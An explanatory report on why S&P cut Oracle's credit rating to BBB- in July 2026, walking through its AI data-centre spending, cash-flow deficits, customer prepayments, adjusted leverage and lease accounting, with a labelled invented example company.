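# Why S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB- in July 2026

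## What did S&P decide, and what does BBB- mean?

On 9 July 2026 S&P Global Ratings, one of the three largest credit rating agencies, lowered its rating of Oracle, the American software and cloud computing company, from BBB to BBB-. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to pay its debts in full and on time, and BBB- is S&P's lowest rating above what investors call junk. Oracle's rating fell because it is building computing capacity to rent to artificial intelligence companies, above all OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and this costs much more cash than the rest of its business brings in.

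S&P cut Oracle's long-term issuer credit rating from BBB to BBB-, according to a summary of its report by PPC Land, a marketing trade news site. This rating is S&P's view of the company as a borrower overall, rather than of any one bond. S&P also lowered Oracle's short-term rating and the rating on its commercial paper (borrowing for a few months at most) from A-2 to A-3. The outlook is stable. S&P admitted that "we underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business".

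S&P had four reasons for the downgrade, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026), a Chinese business news report: Oracle needs more and more capital spending, its path to profit is uncertain, the industry and the competition are changing fast, and too much of the business depends on too few customers. All four concern AI infrastructure. S&P still regards the old software business as the stronger part of Oracle, but objects that it is becoming a smaller share of the company.

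### The scale, the line and the outlook

S&P's long-term scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades to D, for default. Most of the letter grades can have a plus or a minus, and each step on the scale is called a notch. BBB- is the tenth-highest rating.

Ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, while BB+ and below are speculative grade, or junk. S&P defines a BBB company as having adequate capacity to pay its debts, though bad economic conditions are more likely to weaken that capacity than they would for a higher-rated company. A BB company faces large continuing uncertainties that could leave it unable to pay. The step from BBB- to BB+ represents no bigger an increase in risk than the step Oracle has just taken, but it matters more because many investors and lenders have rules that treat junk differently, and some aren't allowed to hold it at all. A-3 is the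 lowest investment-grade category on S&P's short-term scale.

Moody's, another of the big three rating agencies, uses a different scale, on which Baa2 is equivalent to S&P's BBB and Baa3 to BBB-. Ranganathan reported in *Analysis-Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* (Reuters, August 2026) that Moody's rated Oracle Baa2 and Fitch, the third agency, rated it BBB. So after S&P's July cut, Oracle was one notch above junk at S&P and two notches above it at Moody's and Fitch.

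Ratings also differ from market prices. By late November 2026, the cost of insuring against an Oracle default had risen to a level typical of junk-rated companies, even though the agencies still rated Oracle investment grade, according to *Credit Markets Brand Oracle … As Junk Despite Investment-Grade Ratings* (Scott, 2026).

An outlook is the agency's view of where a rating may move over about the next two years. A negative outlook means S&P sees at least a one-in-three chance of a cut in that time. A stable outlook means it does not expect to change the rating, though it still can if events go badly. In Oracle's case, S&P expects the company to get steadily closer to profit on its AI business as new capacity opens.

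S&P had kept Oracle on a negative outlook since July 2025, when it cited the pace of the AI buildout and the possible effect on Oracle's finances but left the rating at BBB. It kept the rating there in February 2026. That month, Oracle said it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year by selling debt and shares to build capacity that its largest cloud customers had already contracted for, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026). After Oracle reported negative cash flow and a very large total of signed leases in its annual results in June, S&P became the first of the three agencies to cut its rating.

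### What Oracle was and what it is building

For most of its history, Oracle sold databases, the software companies use to store and look up their records. It added business applications, including industry software, health-care systems and the NetSuite business suite (Kovar, 2026, *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*). A bank that has run its accounts on an Oracle database for twenty years is reluctant to switch suppliers, so this revenue recurs every year, and it takes little new equipment to earn.

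The other business, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, rents out computers on which customers run their own programs. AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power because training and running a large model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together. Fortune (2025) described a massive data-centre buildout for OpenAI and named TikTok and Meta as other major cloud customers.

Cloud infrastructure made up 27% of Oracle's revenue in fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026, and S&P expects that share to reach almost 60% by fiscal 2028. In the quarter to August 2026, infrastructure revenue rose 121% from a year earlier while the older software segment shrank by 3%, according to Scott. In October, Oracle (2026) told investors it expected total revenue of more than $225 billion in fiscal 2030, which means growth of over 35% a year from fiscal 2026. Because the software segment is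 shrinking, nearly all of that growth would have to come from renting out computers.

Oracle is one of a few companies building on this scale. S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) groups it with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. Such companies are usually called hyperscalers, meaning operators of very large data centres.

Oracle leases most of the data centres it is adding from developers, typically for 15 to 19 years. It fills them with chips and other equipment and sells the computing power to customers. Its best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, is part of Stargate, a programme to build AI infrastructure across the United States. In July 2025, Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

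With this approach, Oracle pays for the chips upfront and pays rent on the buildings over most of two decades.

### Cash flow, leverage and backlog in a small company

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as chips and data-centre equipment. Accountants spread this cost over the life of the equipment as depreciation, so a company can report a profit in a year when far more cash went out than came in. S&P's main measure of cash burn is free operating cash flow, which is the cash the business generates minus that year's capex. Oracle and most newspapers call it "free cash flow".

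Larch, an invented software company, has revenue of $100 million a year and running costs of $60 million. The remaining $40 million is its EBITDA, short for earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (amortisation is depreciation for things like patents). Larch pays $10 million in interest and taxes, spends $10 million on equipment and pays the other $20 million to its shareholders. It owes $100 million.

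Then an AI start-up signs a five-year contract to rent computing power from Larch for $25 million a year. Larch first has to buy $70 million of chips, and it borrows to cover any shortfall.

| $ million | Year before the contract | Year of building |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 40 | 40 |
| Interest and taxes | 10 | 10 |
| Cash from operations | 30 | 30 |
| Capital expenditure | 10 | 80 |
| Free operating cash flow | +20 | −50 |
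| Debt at the end of the year | 100 | 150 |
| Leverage (debt divided by EBITDA) | 2.5x | 3.75x |

Larch's software sells as well as before, but the company looks much more indebted because it borrows a year before the income arrives. If the chips then come into use and cost $5 million a year to run, EBITDA rises to $60 million and leverage drops back to 2.5x before Larch has repaid anything. Oracle is asking its lenders to wait for a similar improvement on a larger scale. If the start-up fails before the chips come into use and nobody else wants them, Larch's EBITDA stays at $40 million and its debt at $150 million while the chips get older.

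Larch can reduce its borrowing in the first year. If the start-up pays $30 million in advance, the cash deficit shrinks to $20 million, debt rises only to $120 million, and leverage rises only to 3.0x. If Larch also sells $20 million of new shares, it needs no new debt, but its existing shareholders then own a smaller share of the company. Oracle is both taking advance payments and selling new shares.

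S&P forecasts that Oracle will have a free operating cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027 and adjusted leverage above 4x, the limit S&P had set for a BBB rating. Adjusted leverage is the ratio of debt to EBITDA after S&P has changed both by its own rules, which can alter the result considerably. Ranganathan reports that debt was about 4.3 times EBITDA based on Oracle's accounts for May 2026, but 3.6 times based on an estimate by S&P analyst Andrew Chang.

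EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is small for a company that mostly writes software but a large, recurring cost for one that must replace its chips every few years. Two companies with the same leverage may therefore not be equally able to pay their debts. It helps to look at cash flow as well, which includes the full cost of the chips.

The last measure is the backlog, or remaining performance obligations (RPO), which is contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. When Larch signs its five-year contract at $25 million a year, its RPO is $125 million, which then falls by $25 million a year as Larch delivers. RPO is not cash or profit, and Larch collects it only if the computers are running on time and the customer can still pay. Oracle's RPO was $638 billion at the end of fiscal 2026, about half of it from OpenAI, and $664 billion a quarter later.

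### How big is the buildout?

Reports on the downgrade give several different sums for what Oracle is building. These measure different things, though they are easy to mistake for competing estimates.

The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* refers to a "$250 billion data-centre expansion plan". This figure is probably rent rather than a construction budget. It most likely comes from a February report in Fortune by Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), which said Oracle had nearly $250 billion of long-term lease commitments tied to data centres.

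The roughly $260 billion reported with the June results looks like the same quantity a few months later. It is the total of the leases Oracle had signed for data centres that the owners had not yet handed over. Accountants call these leases "not yet commenced", and they stay off the balance sheet until they commence. S&P expects them to start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029. Spread evenly over 15 to 19 years, $260 billion comes to about $14 billion to $17 billion a year once every site is open.

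When Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating and kept its negative outlook on 2 November 2026, it estimated that the whole AI infrastructure programme could exceed $500 billion, as Eastmoney's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported. That total is larger than the $260 billion in uncommenced leases mostly because it includes chips as well as the leased sites. Subtracting the leases leaves about $240 billion for chips, other equipment and any sites already running. This is at least consistent with Oracle's spending. Oracle spent more than $55 billion on data centres in fiscal 2026 and has guided to capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion for fiscal 2027. Those two years account for around $150 billion, and construction will continue after them.

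The Moody's estimate is unrelated to the $500 billion headline figure for Stargate, which covers the whole initiative. Oracle's agreement with OpenAI is only one part of Stargate. Oracle also doesn't have to fund all of its own programme, because customers have prepaid for some of the hardware in its large AI contracts and supply some of it themselves. Oracle puts the combined total of these contributions at $75 billion, according to The Next Web.

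The Moody's figure best describes Oracle's total commitment, though it is an estimate with no firm upper end. The $260 billion is firmer because Oracle has signed the leases, but it leaves out the chips, which Oracle has to pay for first. The $90 billion to $95 billion of capital expenditure falls due in a single year, while some of the leased buildings will not open until fiscal 2028 or 2029.

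## How much cash is Oracle burning, and why did S&P's forecasts miss it?

Oracle's capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and S&P expects the gap to reach nearly $42 billion in fiscal 2027. In July 2025, S&P had forecast a small surplus for fiscal 2026. Oracle's revenue that year almost exactly matched S&P's forecast, but its capital expenditure was twice the forecast.

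### From break-even to a $24 billion deficit

Oracle's operations generated $20.8 billion of cash in fiscal 2025, and its capital expenditure was $21.2 billion, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the American securities regulator. That left free cash flow of minus $0.4 billion. In fiscal 2026, its operations generated $32.0 billion, but capital expenditure rose to $55.7 billion.

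Oracle still reported a net profit of $17.1 billion for fiscal 2026, including a one-off gain of $2.7 billion from selling its stake in the chip designer Ampere. Most of the difference between the profit and the cash deficit is spending on chips that Oracle has not yet recorded as depreciation.

Oracle's capital expenditure was 17% of revenue in fiscal 2023, 37% in fiscal 2025 and 83% in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, Oracle (2026) expects revenue of at least $90 billion, and its guidance implies capital expenditure about equal to revenue.

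These sums mostly leave out the leased buildings. Oracle starts paying rent only when a developer hands over a finished site, its then finance chief, Doug Kehring, told investors in December 2025 (Ford and King, 2025, *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending*). The rent then comes out of operating cash flow, so the buildings will reduce free cash flow later than the chips do.

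Free cash flow also leaves out dividends, which cost Oracle another $5.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle covered all of this mainly by selling bonds, and it sold more than it needed for the year, so its cash and securities rose from $11.2 billion to $31.9 billion. It was in no danger of running out of money in May 2026, but it can keep building at this pace only if investors keep funding it.

In September 2025, Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 misses, but sees OCI revenue surging over next 4 years* included an analyst's remark that none of Oracle's competitors had gone cash-flow negative in a quarter. By August 2026, however, S&P Global Ratings expected negative free operating cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027. Oracle will therefore be seeking funding at the same time as several larger companies.

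### How the forecasts moved

| Year | Forecast or result | Capital expenditure ($ billion) | Free cash flow ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | S&P, July 2025 | nearly 27 | about +1 |
| | Oracle, September 2025 | about 35 | – |
| | Oracle, December 2025 | about 50 | – |
| | Result | 55.7 | −23.7 |
| Fiscal 2027 | S&P, before the downgrade | 60 | −24 |
| | Oracle's guidance | 90 to 95 | – |
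| | S&P, July 2026 | in line with guidance | nearly −42 |

In July 2025, S&P forecast revenue of about $67 billion for fiscal 2026, and Oracle reported $67.4 billion. S&P also forecast capital expenditure of nearly $27 billion and free operating cash flow of about $1 billion, which implies about $28 billion of cash from operations. Oracle beat that by about $4 billion. The whole miss came from capital expenditure, which was almost $29 billion higher than S&P expected.

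Oracle's backlog grew from $138 billion to $638 billion over those twelve months. As in the Larch example, Oracle spends money on a new contract before it earns revenue from it, so S&P could forecast revenue correctly and still be far off on spending.

S&P also knew that its July 2025 figure was probably too low. Oracle had announced several large cloud contracts on 30 June and expected one of them to bring in more than $30 billion a year from fiscal 2028. S&P warned that these contracts would probably push capital spending above its forecast, and partly for that reason put the rating on a negative outlook that month.

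Oracle also underestimated its own spending. In September 2025, it expected to spend about $35 billion in fiscal 2026, Constellation Research reported. Three months later it raised that forecast by $15 billion, and it then spent more than $5 billion above the higher figure. By March 2026, free cash flow over the previous twelve months had reached minus $24.7 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’*. Outside analysts have to start from the company's plans, so spending is hard for them to forecast when the company keeps revising those plans.

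S&P had also forecast capital expenditure of $60 billion for fiscal 2027, but Oracle's guidance was 50% to 58% higher. S&P attributed most of the increase to rising component costs and new contract wins, PPC Land reported. The split between the two matters because new contracts bring in revenue later, whereas higher component costs mean Oracle pays more for the same computing capacity. Oracle can pass those costs on in contracts it has yet to sign, but perhaps not in those where it has already agreed a price.

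New contracts raised Oracle's backlog by $85 billion in the last three months of its fiscal year, from the $553 billion it reported for the end of February 2026.

S&P admitted that it had underestimated both the size of Oracle's investment and its effect on the company's creditworthiness. In *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026), an accounting professor at Purdue University, reports that S&P described itself on a 13 July call with investors as "playing catch up" with Oracle's capital expenditure. Both of S&P's misses were in the same direction, which is a reason to think its new spending forecast is more likely too low than too high.

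### Where the $42 billion comes from

S&P's forecast deficit is much smaller than Oracle's capital expenditure guidance might suggest, partly because customers are paying for some of the equipment. The sum for fiscal 2027 goes as follows:

1. Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion.
2. It expects its net cash outlay, after customers' contributions, to be around $70 billion. Customers would therefore cover $20 billion to $25 billion.
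3. S&P forecasts a free operating cash flow deficit of nearly $42 billion. With capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion, this implies operating cash flow of $48 billion to $53 billion.
4. S&P's forecast counts customers' prepayments as part of that operating cash flow. Without them, the rest of Oracle's business would generate about $28 billion, which is also the difference between the $70 billion net outlay and the $42 billion deficit.

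Oracle gave the first figure and the net outlay, and S&P gave the deficit. The other figures are inferred from these. The table compares them with figures for the two previous years.

| $ billion | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow before prepayments | 20.8 | 27.4 | about 28 (inferred) |
| Customer prepayments | 0 | 4.6 | 20 to 25 (inferred) |
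| Operating cash flow | 20.8 | 32.0 | 48 to 53 (inferred) |
| Capital expenditure | 21.2 | 55.7 | 90 to 95 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | nearly −42 |

Oracle expects its revenue to grow by about a third in fiscal 2027, yet S&P's forecast implies that its operations will generate hardly any more cash than the year before, excluding prepayments (top row). Higher interest payments probably explain part of this, because Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds during fiscal 2026 and paid less than a full year's interest on them that year. Rent and power for newly opened data centres probably explain another part.

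The comparison is only approximate. S&P makes its own adjustments to cash flow, and its figure for fiscal 2025 was slightly positive while Oracle's was slightly negative. S&P's forecast also includes "other timing impacts" besides prepayments. The $4.6 billion for fiscal 2026 covers only prepayments that Oracle received well ahead of the service, so the total may be higher.

Without customers' prepayments, S&P's forecast deficit would be $62 billion to $67 billion. S&P's old forecast of $60 billion of capital expenditure and a $24 billion deficit implied operating cash flow of $36 billion. Expected spending has since risen by $30 billion to $35 billion, but the expected deficit has risen by only $18 billion. The prepayments probably account for most of the difference.

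### Are prepayments really operating cash?

When a customer prepays for chips, Oracle records the payment as operating cash flow and the chip purchase as capital expenditure, which makes both figures larger. If the customer supplies the chips instead, the purchase doesn't pass through Oracle's cash flow. So two contracts that cost Oracle the same can add very different amounts to its capital expenditure.

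When a customer prepays, Oracle records a liability called deferred revenue, which it reduces as it supplies computing power. If the sum is significant and more than a year passes between the payment and the service, accounting rules treat the payment as a loan from the customer. Oracle then records interest expense at roughly the rate it would pay to borrow.

Suppose Larch, the invented software company, can borrow at 6% and receives $30 million from its start-up customer two years before it supplies the service. Over those two years the liability grows to $33.7 million, and Larch records the $3.7 million increase as interest expense, though it pays no interest in cash. When it supplies the service, it records $33.7 million of revenue, though it received only $30 million. This raises EBITDA slightly, because EBITDA includes the extra revenue and excludes the interest. The effect on Oracle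 has been tiny so far. Oracle called the interest immaterial in fiscal 2026 and had received no such prepayments in the previous two years.

Prepayments have since become much larger. *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a highly critical analysis of Oracle's ratings, argues that they made up nearly half of operating cash flow in the quarter to August 2026. It also argues that Oracle's own accounting treats them as a loan and that they should not be in operating cash flow.

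Oracle reported operating cash flow of $23 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Its capital expenditure was $28.45 billion before customer prepayments and $17.97 billion after them, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. The prepayments were therefore about $10.5 billion, or 46% of operating cash flow. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) reported a free cash flow deficit of $5.4 billion. Without the prepayments, the deficit would have been about $16 billion.

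Dubitsky's claim about the accounting is partly right. Oracle records interest on prepayments that come well ahead of the service, but it classes the liability as deferred revenue and expects to settle it in computing power. A bond, by contrast, has to be repaid in cash on a fixed date whether or not the data centre is working. Prepayment also protects Oracle if the customer later fails, because the customer has already paid for some of the chips. Oracle also doesn't include all of its equipment financing in operating cash flow. In fiscal 2026 it received $3.3 billion of short-term financing for capital expenditure and reported it under financing, where it does not improve free cash flow.

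Dubitsky has a better case when the $23 billion is used to judge Oracle's earning power. Prepayments depend on Oracle signing new contracts or reaching new stages of old ones, so they may not recur. They also use up future cash, because Oracle will have received the money years before it supplies the computing power and reports the revenue. The prepayments that shrink the deficit in fiscal 2027 will therefore make it harder to generate cash in the years when S&P expects Oracle to recover. The figure with prepayments shows how much Oracle has to raise from investors this year, while the figure without them is a better guide to what the business produces.

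Even without prepayments, operating cash flow in the August quarter would have been about $12.6 billion, compared with a total of about $8 billion a year earlier. Oracle kept its capital expenditure guidance for the year, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the September earnings call. If spending stays within that guidance, Oracle needs only $8 billion to $10 billion of operating cash flow, including prepayments, in each of the remaining three quarters to match S&P's forecast.

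That suggests the deficit could turn out smaller than $42 billion. But Oracle's cash flow is very uneven. Ford and King's figures for the quarter to November 2025 imply operating cash flow of about $2 billion, down from $8 billion the quarter before. Oracle has also already received 40% to 50% of the prepayments its guidance implies for the year. At the August quarter's pace, its capital expenditure would reach about $114 billion for the year, well above its guidance, so Oracle has to slow its spending to stay within that guidance.

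### When does cash flow turn positive?

S&P expects the deficit to peak in fiscal 2027 and free operating cash flow to be positive by fiscal 2029. It expects a deficit of about $25 billion in fiscal 2028, as Vandit P reported on the bond-trading site BondbloX. The forecast deficits for fiscal 2027 and 2028, plus the $23.7 billion that Oracle burned in fiscal 2026, total around $91 billion before dividends.

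The timing of the spending fits Oracle's backlog, because much of the equipment has to be in place before the revenue can arrive. At the end of fiscal 2026, Oracle expected to turn about 12% of its $638 billion backlog into revenue within a year, 34% in the two years after that, and another 34% in the following two. That is about $77 billion in fiscal 2027, then an average of about $108 billion a year in fiscal 2028 and 2029.

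Oracle's finance chief, Hilary Maxson, described the individual projects in similar terms on the September call, saying that once a project starts to ramp up, it soon turns nearly all of its after-tax EBITDA into free cash flow. This makes sense for a single data centre, where most of the spending comes at the start. But it doesn't show when the whole company's free cash flow will turn positive, since Oracle keeps starting new projects and will eventually have to replace the old chips if it wants to keep renting out the sites.

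Oracle said in its annual report that it expects capital expenditure to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and later years. Even if spending stayed at $90 billion to $95 billion, Oracle would need about three times its fiscal 2026 operating cash flow to break even in fiscal 2029. Oracle can meet S&P's date only if its AI business produces cash very quickly or it cuts its own spending, for instance by getting more customers to supply their own chips.

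Koharki gives an earlier date, writing that S&P forecasts positive free cash flow in 2028 and that missing this forecast could put pressure on the rating. He appears to be mistaken about the forecast. Vandit P gives a specific deficit for fiscal 2028, and PPC Land's more detailed account gives fiscal 2029 as the date in both S&P's main forecast and its conditions for another downgrade. A mix-up between calendar and fiscal years might explain the difference, because Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028.

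Koharki objects that S&P gave an investment-grade rating to a company whose recovery rests on a single forecast year of positive cash flow. The correction does not help Oracle, because S&P actually forecasts a deficit in that year too, and no positive cash flow until fiscal 2029.

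## How does S&P measure Oracle's debt, and which limit did Oracle cross?

Until its cash flow turns positive, Oracle has to borrow or sell shares to cover its deficits. S&P judges how well the company can carry its debt partly by adjusted leverage, which was 3.6x in May 2026, below the 4x limit for a BBB rating. Oracle was still under that limit when S&P cut its rating in July, but S&P forecast that leverage would exceed it in fiscal 2027, rising to the mid-4x area.

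### How S&P gets from 4.3x to 3.6x

Oracle had $129.5 billion of debt in May 2026, about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $30.1 billion. S&P starts from reported figures like these and adjusts them by rules set out in S&P Global Ratings' *Corporate Methodology* (2019). Four of the adjustments matter most for Oracle:

- **Cash:** S&P subtracts cash and investments that a company could quickly use to repay debt.
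- **Leases:** S&P treats a lease as a form of borrowing, because the company has to make payments for years. It adds the lease liability on the balance sheet to debt. It also adds the rent back to EBITDA, so as not to count the same cost twice.
- **Share-based pay:** S&P adds this back to EBITDA, because paying staff in shares uses no cash.
- **Hybrid securities:** These have features of both debt and shares. S&P counts all, half or none of their value as debt, depending on how closely they resemble shares.

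Under S&P Global Ratings' guidance to the *Corporate Methodology* (2019), S&P doesn't add back restructuring costs, because it thinks most companies have to restructure from time to time. It also leaves out gains from selling a business, so Oracle's $2.7 billion gain on Ampere doesn't help the ratio.

The table applies the main adjustments to Oracle's accounts, one after another. It is reconstructed from public figures, so it won't match S&P's calculation exactly.

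| Step | Debt ($ billion) | EBITDA ($ billion) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported figures | 129.5 | 30.1 | 4.3x |
| Add $4.8 billion of share-based pay to EBITDA | 129.5 | 34.9 | 3.7x |
| Subtract $31.9 billion of cash and securities | 97.6 | 34.9 | 2.8x |
| Add $16.3 billion of leases | 113.9 | 34.9 | 3.3x |
| Add $13 billion of purchase obligations | 126.9 | 34.9 | 3.6x |

The last step gives S&P's figure, but S&P may not have counted the purchase obligations. The lease figure comes from Oracle's November 2025 balance sheet and excludes payments due within a year. It had grown by almost $5 billion in the previous six months, so leases that started between November and May could explain much of the gap instead. The table also leaves out the rent that S&P adds back to EBITDA. Including it would lower the ratio a little.

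Because S&P subtracts cash, selling bonds doesn't raise adjusted leverage until Oracle spends the money. Selling shares lowers it immediately.

### Why did the rating fall when the forecast improved?

PPC Land reported that S&P had previously forecast leverage of 4.8x. In July, S&P expected leverage in the mid-4x area for fiscal 2027, and its analyst Andrew Chang later told Ranganathan he expected it to peak at 4.4x in the coming two fiscal years. These forecasts were lower than the earlier one but still above 4x.

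S&P attributed part of the improvement to two share sales. Oracle sold $5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock in February 2026 and planned to sell $20 billion of common stock during the year. The preferred stock pays a fixed dividend and must convert into common stock on a set date, so Oracle doesn't have to repay it in cash.

By a rough estimate, the $25 billion of new equity lowers leverage by about 0.5x. This assumes that adjusted EBITDA grows in line with Oracle's revenue guidance, to about $46.6 billion in fiscal 2027. Without the new equity, S&P's leverage forecast would have been about 4.9x, slightly worse than before. The ratio improved because shareholders put in more money, even though S&P now expected a much larger cash deficit.

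Customers' prepayments also reduce Oracle's adjusted debt when the cash arrives, because S&P's formula doesn't count them as debt. If S&P treated them as loans, the $20 billion to $25 billion that Oracle seems to expect in fiscal 2027 would raise forecast peak leverage to 4.8x or 4.9x, above S&P's 4.5x limit for a further cut. Dubitsky's complaint about the accounting therefore matters more for leverage than for cash flow.

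S&P had kept Oracle at BBB despite the 4.8x forecast. Its limits apply to leverage it expects to last, so a company can exceed them temporarily without a downgrade. In July 2025, S&P said it could lower the rating if leverage stayed above the limit over the next two years with no clear path down, according to Investing.com's *Oracle faces negative outlook at S&P as cloud growth strains cash flow*. A year later, S&P forecast two more years of large cash deficits, which made a quick recovery less plausible. It had also become more worried about the AI business itself.

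S&P had tolerated higher leverage before. In June 2022 Oracle bought Cerner, a health-records company, and S&P calculated that the purchase brought leverage to 5x, or 4x without a large litigation payment. S&P cut the rating by only one notch, from BBB+ to BBB, in *Oracle Corp. Rating Lowered To 'BBB' On Cerner Acquisition* (2022). At that time Oracle could reduce its debt by buying back fewer of its own shares, and leverage had fallen to 3.3x by May 2025. It can't do the same now because its capital expenditure exceeds its cash from operations.

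S&P did not expect the lower leverage to last. It wrote in 2022 that after paying down debt, Oracle "will probably find new opportunities to leverage its balance sheet".

### Where did the 4x limit come from?

The limit for a BBB rating used to be lower. In June 2022, S&P said it could cut Oracle to BBB- if the company seemed unlikely to keep leverage below the mid-3x area. The limit was 3.5x in July 2025 and 4x by July 2026.

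Dubitsky says he wrote about the change in December 2025, quoting S&P's acknowledgement that it had "loosened" its downgrade trigger. If S&P changed the trigger only once, it did so between July and December 2025. In a single quarter during that period, Oracle's commitments under leases that had not yet started rose from $100 billion to $248 billion, according to *Oracle Lease Commits*, an analysis by the credit research firm CreditSights.

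S&P probably loosened the limit because it expected Oracle's debt to rise before the income from its new contracts arrived. In July 2025 it had described the cloud strategy as good for Oracle in the long term but a credit risk in the near term, and a higher limit gives Oracle more time for that income to arrive. This is an inference from S&P's general view of Oracle, and a less charitable reading is possible. Dubitsky's December article questioned whether the rating agencies believed their own ratings, and raising a limit just as a company is about to break it does look awkward.

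Oracle's leverage was 3.6x in May 2026, already above the old limit, and was forecast to rise further. Under the old rule, S&P would have had a strong case for cutting the rating earlier, perhaps by the end of 2025. The looser limit delayed the downgrade by some months.

To return to BBB, Oracle would have to reduce leverage towards the mid-3x range, roughly the old limit, and keep it there. Rating agencies often set a stricter standard for an upgrade than for avoiding a downgrade, so this doesn't necessarily mean S&P regrets changing the limit.

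### When do the $260 billion of leases count as debt?

PPC Land reports that S&P added $260 billion of lease commitments to its calculation of Oracle's debt, along with $13 billion of purchase obligations, mostly for data-centre power. S&P can't have added the full amounts, because they would bring reported debt to $402.5 billion, or 13.4 times reported EBITDA, and S&P's own ratio for May 2026 was 3.6 times.

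S&P's published method does not treat a commitment to buy goods or services as debt if the company hasn't received them yet, because the seller still has to deliver. The same principle seems to apply to data centres that developers haven't handed over, so the leases would enter the ratio when Oracle gets the use of the buildings and the liability appears on its balance sheet. CreditSights' own measure of net leverage stayed at 2.8x even as the uncommenced leases more than doubled.

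The amount counted as debt is also smaller than the total rent, because a payment due in 15 years is worth less than one due today. If Larch, the invented software company, agrees to rent a data centre for 15 years at $3 million a year, the rent totals $45 million, but its present value is about $27 million at a 7% annual discount rate.

Signing the lease doesn't change Larch's leverage. If the developer hands over the building when the year of construction ends, Larch's debt rises from $150 million to $177 million and its leverage rises from 3.75x to 4.4x. Once the AI start-up is using the chips and EBITDA reaches $60 million, leverage falls to 3.0x.

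A site that opens in the last month of a fiscal year adds its whole lease to debt but only one month of income to that year's EBITDA. Oracle will open one site after another until fiscal 2029, so its leverage will look worse during that period than it would after all the sites had run for a full year.

If Oracle pays the $260 billion evenly over 17 years, the middle of the range for its leases, the rent is $15.3 billion a year. This has a present value of about $149 billion at 7%, the rate S&P uses for companies that don't put their leases on the balance sheet. Oracle uses its own rate, but 7% is probably close, since its new bonds in November 2026 paid between 7% and 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). A higher borrowing rate makes the lease liability smaller, even though the rent stays the same.

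S&P's forecast for fiscal 2027 can be used to check how much of this it has counted. Adjusted leverage of 3.6x in May 2026 implies adjusted debt of about $126 billion. Adding the $42 billion deficit and about $6 billion of dividends, then subtracting $20 billion raised from new shares, gives $154 billion for May 2027 before any new leases. The table divides this debt by the estimated EBITDA of $46.6 billion to get leverage, and shows how different amounts of new leases would change it.

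| Leases added by May 2027 | Adjusted debt ($ billion) | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 154 | 3.3x |
| One third, at present value | 204 | 4.4x |
| All, at present value | 303 | 6.5x |
| All, at the full $260 billion | 414 | 8.9x |

Only the second row fits S&P's forecast. S&P most likely spread the leases over its fiscal 2027 to 2029 forecast, adding each group when it expects the sites to open. PPC Land's description makes sense if it refers to that whole period.

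The one-third share is uncertain because it depends on the EBITDA estimate. If the AI business turns out less profitable and EBITDA reaches only $42 billion, a ratio of 4.4x leaves room for about $31 billion of new leases rather than $50 billion. But EBITDA would have to roughly double in a year, to $69 billion, for all the leases to fit.

On these assumptions, the leases push Oracle over the limit. Without them, leverage would fall in fiscal 2027 despite the record cash deficit, because EBITDA would grow faster than debt.

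It is less clear whether the purchase obligations count as debt. Under its guidance, S&P can count some take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to make a minimum payment whether or not it takes the goods. Contracts to supply power to data centres can include this requirement. Counting the whole $13 billion would add about 0.4x to leverage in May 2026 and 0.3x a year later. That is a small change overall, but it is larger than the gap between S&P's forecast peak for leverage and its next limit.

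### Will leverage fall after fiscal 2027?

About two thirds of the leases would still be to come. If another third came in fiscal 2028, it would add $50 billion to adjusted debt. That year's forecast deficit and dividends would add about $31 billion, bringing adjusted debt to $285 billion. To keep leverage at 4.4x, Oracle would need about $65 billion of adjusted EBITDA, 39% more than in fiscal 2027.

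S&P's revenue forecast makes that look achievable. Koharki reports that S&P expects revenue to grow by 239% between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2028. That implies an increase from $42.4 billion to about $144 billion, which is 60% more than Oracle's guidance for fiscal 2027. EBITDA could grow more slowly than revenue and still keep leverage from rising. But if sites open on time and customers are slow to start using them, Oracle will take on the lease debt before it earns the income from those sites.

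In S&P's forecast, Oracle's interest costs rise by 271% between fiscal 2022 and 2028, while its debt rises by 412%. Koharki also finds this implausible, saying it can happen only if Oracle's interest rates fall substantially. He is wrong if the debt figures are S&P's adjusted ones, because S&P subtracts cash from debt but generally doesn't subtract the interest earned on that cash from interest costs.

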